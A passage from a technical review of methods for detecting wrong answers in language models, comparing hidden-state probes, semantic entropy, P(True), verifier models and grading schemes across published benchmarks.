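Their sum is $\mu_A-\mu_D$, the direction a probe learns when its examples are right answers that the model accepts (A) and wrong answers that it rejects (D). Suppose the hidden states have two numbers, the first responding to whether the model accepts the answer and the second to whether the answer is correct. The averages are (3, 1) for A, (0, 1) for right answers that the model rejects (B), (3, 0) for wrong answers that it accepts (C), and (0, 0) for D. Along the learned direction, (3, 1), these averages score 10 for A, 9 for C, 1 for B and 0 for D. The probe separates A from D but still scores confident errors above correct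 answers that the model doubts.

Lu found this pattern in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu fitted the directions on mathematics problems and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In the conflict cases, the opinion direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44, worse than chance in all eight tests. Since the right answers in these cases are the ones the model rejects, an AUROC of 0.3 for correctness corresponds to 0.7 for the model's opinion. Even a direction fitted only to right and wrong labels ranked group C above group B every time.

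The opinion direction also carried over to MMLU and to TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with AUROCs above 0.5 in all 16 tests. This is consistent with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that their probe predicted Gemma's verdict far better than anything else they tried.

Lu included only questions that produced both a right and a wrong answer, and only when the model held a firm opinion of each, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary answer falls into group B or C. A probe that reads the model's opinion of an answer is still useful when that opinion is right. It fails when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a user would most want an independent check. The result applies to probes that read an answer, as P(True) does, and doesn't show that P(IK) has the same weakness.

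### Two attempts at the same question

Another way to rule out difficulty is to compare two answers from one model to the same question. Because the difficulty is the same for both, only something about the attempt can separate a right answer from a wrong one. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Most of the questions were logic puzzles that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

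Kirin had earlier read the hidden states up to the line where the model gives its final answer. But 56% of the usable answers stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been evaluating an answer already given instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in responses that had not yet stated an answer.

On the first set of 599 puzzles, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same 48 tokens. Token probabilities are a weak baseline, however, because they contain little information about how hard a puzzle is. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin added six simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline reached 0.681, and the hidden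 states alone reached 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain whose 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

The comparison within questions gave a clearer result. The test portion of the second set had 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of these pairs, and the baseline did so in 52%. So the hidden states contained information about the particular attempt, beyond the question's difficulty, that a predictor using only the question could not have.

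However, the signal was also present in the text. A classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, and DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the text, picked it in 72%. The text classifiers were less consistent on the first set. DeBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.770 across questions, about the same as the probe, but fell to 0.523 when Kirin graded each response by its first answer instead of its last. The probe scored 0.777 under that rule.

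The probe and the text readers may have been picking up haste. In the second set, the wrong answer came before the right one in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others, even though the answers nearly always came after the 48 tokens it had read. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it is more tentative.

The effect may also be specific to this model and task. On GSM8K, the probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 53% of 253 pairs. On logic puzzles with a sibling model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals included 50%, the rate expected by chance.

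## Wrong answers that repeat and right answers that vary

Semantic entropy treats varying answers to a repeated question as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. This can mislead, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time, or several different answers that are all correct.

### Errors that repeat

Ten sampled answers that all mean the same thing have a semantic entropy of 0 whether or not they are true, so a repeated misconception gets the same score as a repeated fact.

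Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions and trivia. Their test compares a greedy answer with 15 samples at temperature 0.5. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as small models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors. For example, if a small model makes 400 errors and a larger one makes 200, and 100 are self-consistent in each case, the share rises from a quarter to a half.

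To see which detectors suffer, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model. Both contained right answers, but the wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. These are the AUROCs, averaged over four models and both kinds of question:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
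| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Every method got worse, and semantic entropy went from the best of the three methods that need no training to the worst. It can fall below chance because some right answers vary. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, and so do 70% of right answers, then no wrong answer has a higher entropy than a right one. The 70% of pairs that tie count as half, so the AUROC is 0.35. The lowest value in the tests was 0.36, for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on science questions.

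The temperature probably made the test harder than necessary for semantic entropy. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2 at temperature 1, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. Fifteen samples at 0.5 will then all repeat the wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with 11% for ten samples at temperature 1. Tan and colleagues also computed semantic entropy at 0.5, so the 2024 procedure, which samples at 1, might have caught some of these errors.

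Farquhar and colleagues had limited their claim to confabulations in advance, so by their standard a score of 0 for a repeated error is not a failure of the method. Tan and colleagues accept that the 2024 work acknowledged this limit, but object that it did not measure how common such errors are or whether other kinds of detector also miss them. Farquhar and colleagues' defense describes the method fairly, but it is less help to a user, who sees only the 0 and can't tell whether the answer is a fact or a repeated mistake.

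### How often the answers collapse into one meaning

In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how often this happens on material closer to office work. They sampled answers at temperature 1 on seven sets of tasks, including finance questions, trivia, summaries and handwritten cheques. When the model hallucinated, its sampled answers all fell into one group in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the task. The lowest rate was on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, and the highest was on summaries of financial texts. Standard semantic entropy is 0 whenever all the answers fall into one group.

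The top of that range probably overstates how often the model truly repeated itself. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, not by entailment, and they had deliberately filled the financial texts with similar names and nearby figures. Two summaries that differ in one figure will have almost identical embeddings. GPT-5.4's results on the financial summaries support this suspicion. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, while a von Neumann entropy computed from the same similarities without grouping reached 0.75. For GPT-4.1 mini, though, the ungrouped version did no better than chance (0.47), so the grouping can't be the only cause.

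They then checked whether token probabilities could help on questions where all the sampled answers fell into one group. Their score, TopK, has two parts. The first is the entropy among the few most probable tokens at each position, averaged over all the sampled answers. The second is the variance between answers in their average token log-probability. For these questions, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for the others in six of the seven datasets. The exception was SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage in the prompt.

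Even so, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated single-group cases, depending on the set, had a TopK score below the median for the answers that were not hallucinated. A useless score would put about 50% below it. Token probabilities helped considerably in detecting these hallucinations on some tasks and not at all on others. They missed errors that the model repeated and also wrote with high probability at every token.

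Drawing more samples also doesn't help if the model consistently favors the wrong answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs. If the model had been equally likely to get every question right, that figure would have been at most 0.6% in three of the four settings. The errors must therefore be concentrated on questions where the model chooses one wrong option more often than the right one.

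They also estimated how strongly the model preferred each wrong option, using only the other runs on the same question, and simulated independent votes from those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong runs on GPQA, 59% to 78% on AIME competition mathematics problems, and nearly all of it for five open models on both tests. Agreement still partly predicted correctness, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as "graded evidence, not certification".

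### Why the output probabilities are not enough

Let $p$ be the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible meanings of its answer. Any score computed only from $p$ is the same for two questions with the same $p$, even if the model is right on one and wrong on the other. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) use this to explain precisely why entropy usually works anyway.

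For a question with one right answer, they measure missing knowledge as $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. This is 0 if the model puts all its probability on the right answer and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. High entropy always implies some missing knowledge, because a model that spreads its probability over many meanings can't have given much of it to the right one. Low entropy allows only a weaker conclusion. The chance that little knowledge is missing, given low entropy, is at least

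$$1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\cdot P_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the model's average of $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$ over all questions, $P_{\text{low}}$ is the share of questions with low entropy, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the most probable meaning can have on those questions. If low entropy means below 0.20, for example, $\gamma$ is 0.95. If 80% of questions fall below that level, the bound is 0.92 when $\bar L$ is 0.2 and 0.58 when $\bar L$ is 1.

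Nothing about the individual question changed between those two cases. How much to trust a low-entropy answer depends on the model's record on other questions, which $p$ does not contain. Entropy is a reasonable guide only in subjects where the model is usually right when it is confident.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes a similar argument token by token, with a stronger model standing in for the truth. If $p_M$ is the model's probability for a token $x$ and $p_O$ the stronger model's, their disagreement is

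$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the stronger model gives them the same probabilities, $\delta$ is 0 for both. If the stronger model reverses the probabilities, $\delta$ is 2.20 for one token and −2.20 for the other. The first model's entropy is 0.33 in both cases.

This matters most in long answers, where one false claim can lead to another. A model that has wrongly written that someone trained as a doctor can then name a hospital with little uncertainty. Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy for unsupported claims written by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on claims that started a run of them. There were 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,858 that started a run.

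These arguments apply only to scores computed from the output probabilities. Other information, inside the model or outside it, might reveal the error.

### Looking beyond the probabilities

One candidate lies a single step before the probabilities. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

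Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 10 and 8. Converting logits to probabilities therefore discards their overall level. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that this level reflects how much training the model has had on similar material.

Their method samples and groups answers as semantic entropy does, but scores each group by its energy, which is the negative of the logits. For a group $C$ among $n$ sampled answers, where answer $s$ has $T_s$ tokens, the score is

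$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} z(s_t)$$

Lower energy means more confidence. If a model answers each of two questions ten times and all ten answers agree in both cases, semantic entropy is 0 for both questions. But if the answers' tokens have logits averaging 20 for the first question and 10 for the second, the energies are −20 and −10, and the method treats the second answer as less reliable.

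Ma and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B with English and Chinese factual questions. In some of the data, nearly half of the answers that were the same every time were wrong. On questions whose answers all fell into one group, semantic entropy can only have an AUROC of 0.50, while Semantic Energy had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. Over all questions, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's.

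So the discarded level does contain a little information, but it is likely to be unreliable. The training objective depends only on the model's probabilities, so it doesn't directly fix the overall level, and any link to familiarity is a by-product. The method also needs the logits themselves, so users who get only text or token probabilities can't use it.

Hidden states contain more information than the logits computed from them, and the probes in the table above were the best single-model detectors of self-consistent errors. However, their AUROC was 0.10 to 0.14 lower on these errors than on inconsistent ones, and the gap was larger when the probe was trained on a different question set. This fits the earlier evidence that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model recalls something and believes its answer. The probes also needed labelled examples of the errors they were meant to detect.

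A second model offers information that the first one may lack altogether. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to another model, the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's hidden state as well. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

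$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

They chose $\lambda$ on separate validation questions. The average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other question set, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained and tested on the same set. The verifier processes the answer only once, so this method takes much less computation than sampling from a second model.

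Their comparison of verifiers helps to explain the gain. It used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, on which the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

| Verifier | Weight on verifier ($\lambda$) | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

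Combining the original model's judgment with a small verifier's turns two mediocre judgments into a slightly better one. When the verifier is large, nearly all the weight goes to it, and with Qwen2.5 72B the best setting ignored the original model entirely. Much of the benefit then comes from the larger model's greater knowledge, and a user with access to that model might prefer to have it answer the question. The strongest model available has no larger model to verify its answers, so it can get only the smaller gain from a verifier with a different training history.

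That gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. The 9.6% figure covers all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those where Llama was right. When both models are wrong, their answers match more often. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

A stronger model can also be used while a response is being written. Chakrabarti had such a model score each candidate token and, at positions where the two models diverged strongly, reduced the variance of $\delta$ while keeping its average fixed. This lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% across six models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best setting for each model. The method also requires running the stronger model at every step.

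### Answers that vary without ignorance

Owain Evans's example of the composite number fails in a different way. A composite number is a whole number greater than 1 that isn't prime. Of the integers from 1 to 100, 25 are prime and 1 is neither, which leaves 74 composites. Here are four imaginary models that respond to "Name a composite number between 1 and 100":

| How the model answers | Success rate | Entropy of its answers |
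|---|---|---|
| Picks any integer from 1 to 100 at random | 0.74 | 4.61 |
| Picks one of the 74 composites at random | 1.00 | 4.30 |
| Always says 91 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always says 97 | 0.00 | 0 |

The model in the second row knows what a composite number is, but its entropy is nearly as high as that of the model that is guessing. With only ten samples, both entropies would usually be close to the maximum of 2.30. The last two rows have the same entropy, although 91 is 7 × 13 and 97 is prime.

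The guessing model doesn't know what a composite number is, but it would count as knowing the answer under the 0.5 cut-off. A P(IK) predictor that gave it a 0.74 chance of answering correctly would also be perfectly calibrated.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, gave GPT-3 arithmetic questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". A model that knew all 25 primes and chose evenly among them would give each a probability of 0.04, so its answer would look almost certainly wrong. GPT-3's answer probabilities were far too low on such questions. Their Brier score was 0.374, worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5.

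Judging an answer after the model has given it should avoid the problem of right answers that vary, because "is 7 a prime below 100?" has one right reply however many primes there are. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to judge its own answers in two ways, using only addition and subtraction questions with a single answer. One version learned to state its confidence in words or numbers, and the other to predict "True" or "False". On questions with several right answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, while the true-or-false version scored 0.337, little better than the raw probabilities.

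They attribute the second result to overfitting. The test questions also differed from the training questions in two ways. They had several right answers, and they were easier, with GPT-3 typically getting 65% right compared with 21% in training. A version that had learned to give low confidence would be underconfident here even if the number of right answers made no difference. Training can't explain the low values of the untrained answer probabilities, so they are better evidence that probability was divided among several right answers.

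### Uncertainty in the question and uncertainty from missing knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty that belongs to the question aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. Tomov and colleagues separate them with a second distribution, $p^*$, which gives the true share of each right answer. The model's total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{\text{in the question}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln\frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{from missing knowledge}}$$

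They estimate $p^*$ from how often each answer occurs alongside the subject in text. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The entropy of these shares is 1.1, so even a model with perfect knowledge in this sense would have a semantic entropy of 1.1.

Suppose instead that a question has only one right answer, and the model divides its probability among three answers in the same proportions. If the right answer has probability 0.29, the uncertainty in the question is 0 and the part from missing knowledge is $-\ln 0.29 = 1.24$. The two cases have the same $p$, so no score computed from $p$ can distinguish them.

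Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for every $p$. If the true distribution of answers equals $p$, missing knowledge is 0. If the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely among $K$ possibilities, that answer has a probability of at most $1/K$, so missing knowledge is at least $\ln K$. A self-consistent error is the extreme case, where $p$ gives one answer probability 1 and a different answer is correct.

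A common way to isolate missing knowledge is to compare several models, or several versions of one model. If each is unsure in the same way, the question is presumably open, and if each is sure of something different, knowledge is presumably missing. Mutual information measures this as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies:

$$MI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

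If three models are asked to name one part of the fire triangle and each is certain of a different part, each model's prediction has an entropy of 0 and their average prediction has an entropy of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The mutual information is therefore 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers, even though all three models are right. If the true shares of the three answers are equal, the average prediction matches them exactly.

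Tomov and colleagues tested existing methods on two question sets they built with estimated answer shares, and found that performance dropped to near random. Their standard is demanding. A model that answers "oxygen" 98% of the time and gives each of the other two correct answers 1% of the time has a missing-knowledge score of 2.18, because its answers don't match the shares in the text. Yet a user who asked for one component would get a correct answer every time. Under this definition, a model is ignorant if it fails to reproduce the whole distribution of right answers, even if it is unlikely to give a wrong one.

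Semantic entropy still gives some signal about whether an answer is correct when questions are ambiguous. Pawar and colleagues tested it on AmbigQA, counting any of the listed answers as correct, and it had an AUROC of 0.63 for GPT-4.1 mini. That is modest, but it was the method's best result on the seven datasets, probably because fewer hallucinated answers fell into one group.

AmbigQA also contains underspecified questions. One asks how many jury members there are in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Tomov and colleagues distinguish such questions, which clarification can resolve, from questions like the one about the fire triangle, which have several right answers however precisely someone asks.

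For the jury question, a developer could have the model answer separately for each jurisdiction. If it always gives 12 for England and 15 for Scotland, the entropy is 0 within each version and 0.69 when the two are pooled, so the variation comes from the question's ambiguity. If it gives 12 and 15 equally often for each country, the entropy is 0.69 within each version, so the variation comes from the model's uncertainty. This method only works if the model or a person can list the possible readings.

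Trying to make the same separation using only the sampled answers has achieved little. Pawar and colleagues tested a score that splits the variation among the answers into the two kinds and keeps only the part attributed to missing knowledge. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of ordinary semantic entropy's on all seven sets, for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4. The diverse but correct programs that inflated naive entropy in 2022 pose the same difficulty, because their variety does not indicate missing knowledge.

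Comparing a model with a larger one can help show whether its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which the samples alone do not show. The Kempner Institute's *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* compares the next-token entropies of a small model and a large one and flags the tokens where they differ significantly. After "Oppenheimer obtained his doctorate in", the large model may have low entropy while the small one has high entropy, because the small model lacks the date. After "My favourite colour is", both should have high entropy, because more knowledge would not determine the next word.

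The researchers then train probes on the small model's hidden states to predict these labels, so the large model is needed only during training. The labels are imperfect because the large model is only a stand-in for the truth. If neither model knows a date, both will be uncertain, and the label will wrongly imply that the question has no single right answer, even though someone could look the date up.

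## How the methods compare in tests

P(IK) scores a question before the model answers it, P(True) scores one answer, and semantic entropy scores the whole distribution of answers the model could give. To compare them, researchers have the model answer each question once, grade that answer, and measure how well each score predicts the grade.

The comparison depends on which answer the researchers grade. Suppose a model gets every question in a test right half the time, and the researchers grade one random sample for each. P(IK) and semantic entropy can't do better than an AUROC of 0.5, because they score the question, and no property of the question can predict whether a particular sample is right. P(True) could in principle reach 1, because it scores the sample itself. Grading an answer drawn at a low temperature, which is usually the model's most probable one, reduces the disadvantage of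 P(IK) and semantic entropy.

### The 2024 comparison

Farquhar and colleagues used five sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), questions typed into Google (NQ-Open) and elementary word problems (SVAMP). They took 400 test questions from each set, plus 400 others for the methods that need examples. Six open chat models answered the questions: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. SQuAD questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers left out all such passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. The models answered each question in one sentence, which GPT-4 graded against a reference answer.

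These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was stable across model families and sizes, scoring 0.78 to 0.81. P(True) scored much lower, even though its prompt included up to 20 graded examples from the same question set as well as the sampled answers.

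P(True) improved with model size, as it had in 2022. One would expect this if judging an answer takes some of the same knowledge as producing it. Farquhar and colleagues thought that P(True) might become more competitive for very capable, honest models on subjects the models understand well, but added that a good measure of uncertainty matters most in other cases.

The 0.687 comes from embedding regression, a logistic regression on a frozen model's final hidden state. It stood in for P(IK), for which Kadavath and colleagues had fine-tuned a whole model. The regression also had only 400 training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later found that an even simpler probe needed about 2,560 to reach its full performance, so a better-trained predictor would probably have scored higher.

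The regression's scores fell on unfamiliar question sets, and more training data from the same source would not have prevented this, because features associated with right answers in biomedicine may not be associated with right answers on word problems. Semantic entropy has no training set, so it can't have this kind of mismatch.

The test counted every wrong answer, including errors that a model repeats, which semantic entropy can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because embedding regression did worse even though it can catch other kinds of error. That argument assumes the regression was well trained, and 400 examples may have been too few.

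### Grading by word overlap

All of these figures depend on how the answers were graded. Many tests of error detectors have graded answers by word overlap with a reference answer, usually measured with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts and calculates what share of each text the sequence makes up. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, and an answer typically counts as correct if it scores above 0.3.

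This scoring can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence is one word, which is all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. The score is 0.29, so the answer counts as wrong. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model writes "2 October 1998", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the answer counts as correct.

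*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two automatic graders, ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o mini judge, with human judgment. Three people classified 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to Google questions, in a sample chosen to include many cases where the graders disagreed. Both graders caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" verdicts, compared with 74% of GPT-4o mini's. The 40% and 74% figures would presumably be higher on ordinary answers, because the sample was full of difficult cases.

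The paper then re-scored six detectors on Google questions, trivia and SQuAD. These are the average AUROCs for five of them, with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, model judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
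| Length-normalised naive entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

EigenScore and effective rank both measure how varied a set of hidden states is. With word-overlap grading on Llama, they appeared to match or beat semantic entropy, but they did clearly worse than it with the model judge. Semantic entropy did somewhat worse on Mistral but came first for both models under the model judge, the better grader.

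The paper's largest reported fall is 45.9%, for perplexity with Mistral on Google questions, where the AUROC dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calculates that percentage by dividing the loss by the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score, which still turns an apparently excellent detector into a poor one.

Answer length explains much of the inflation. Word overlap penalises long answers whether or not they are true, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3. Several detectors also respond to length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. A detector that flags long answers therefore appears more accurate when word overlap is used to grade them. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the measured AUROC on Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964, though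 it added no information.

Answer length also helped identify wrong answers, which tended to be longer even when a model judged correctness. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy needs ten samples and an entailment model, but for Mistral it was barely more useful than counting tokens, so a detector's AUROC is hard to interpret without a simple baseline like length.

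The critique doesn't apply to the 2024 averages. Farquhar and colleagues had rejected word overlap for sentence-length answers for the same reason, and used it only in a separate set of experiments with very short answers.

### Short answers and long ones

The 2024 comparison did not include one very simple method, the probability of the model's single answer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) included it among 28 methods tested on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The tasks were trivia, questions about a passage (CoQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

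They measured the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead of AUROC. It starts from a curve that shows how the average quality of the remaining answers changes as a system discards the most doubtful ones. The PRR compares the area under this curve ($A$) with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

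A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than random. It is not on the same scale as AUROC. These are the averages over the four tasks:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Stable LM 2 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Naive entropy | 0.40 | 0.31 |
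| P(True) | −0.03 | 0.03 |

Claim-conditioned probability separates uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording without sampling new answers. At each token, it substitutes the model's other likely choices and uses an entailment model to check whether each substitution keeps the meaning or contradicts it. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to the year it wrote, 0.2 to a different year and 0.2 to a word that neither keeps the meaning nor contradicts it. The method ignores that last word and scores the token 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A claim's score is the product of its token scores. In a separate test on 2,499 claims from biographies written by a chat version of Mistral 7B, the method's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for plain probability and 0.62 for P(True).

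The advantage of plain probability disappears as answers get longer. Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs from all their tasks, including translation and summaries, by number of characters:

| Length of the answer | Probability of the answer | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | −0.22 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.51 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.23 |
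| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | −0.37 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | −0.16 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

Very short answers have few possible wordings, so grouping them by meaning starts to help only when answers are about a sentence long. This helps explain why Nguyen, Gupta and Le found that the probability of a single answer beat semantic entropy on short questions. The answers in the 2024 comparison averaged 96 characters, within the range where semantic entropy has one of its largest advantages in these tests.

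P(True) was close to useless in this benchmark. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that their models were too small to be aware of the gaps in their knowledge, but size can't be the whole explanation. The open chat models that Xie and colleagues tested, including one with only 4 billion parameters, ranked their own trivia answers well. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four chat models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking them to evaluate their own answers was the best of six methods, with an AUROC of 0.688, and semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. That study used only 600 responses, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, the pattern suggests that instruction tuning matters, since a base model may not treat the verification prompt as a request to judge the answer.

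When Vashurin and colleagues tested instruction-tuned chat versions of their models and GPT-4o mini, methods based on sampling still beat P(True) and stated confidence on trivia and CoQA. Stated confidence was best on MMLU, where a model can only pick one of a few letters, so its samples can't differ much.

### More tasks and more languages

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets that went beyond questions and answers to code, summaries and calls to software tools. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and GPT-4o mini labelled the responses. The AUROCs below are averages over the four models:

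| Method | Questions | Mathematics | Code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy probe (SAPLMA) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

This is nearly the reverse of the 2024 ranking, partly because the accuracy probe was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another part of the same dataset. Those conditions are the most favourable for a trained method, since such methods do worst on unfamiliar questions.

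The conditions were also harder for semantic entropy. It had five samples instead of ten. The mathematics prompts asked the models to reason step by step, and an entailment model may put correct solutions with different steps in different groups. The "questions" column includes multiple-choice sets, on which sampling methods had already done poorly in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

Even so, one result suggests that the semantic entropy scores in this benchmark were noisy. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.625, while a probe trained to predict semantic entropy reached 0.810. Kossen and colleagues, by contrast, found that such probes did worse than semantic entropy itself on new tasks. A probe can beat the signal it was trained to predict if training averages out random errors in the labels, or if the probe picks up other information about correctness. The low scores in the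 table may therefore reflect how the benchmark computed semantic entropy as well as the limits of the method.

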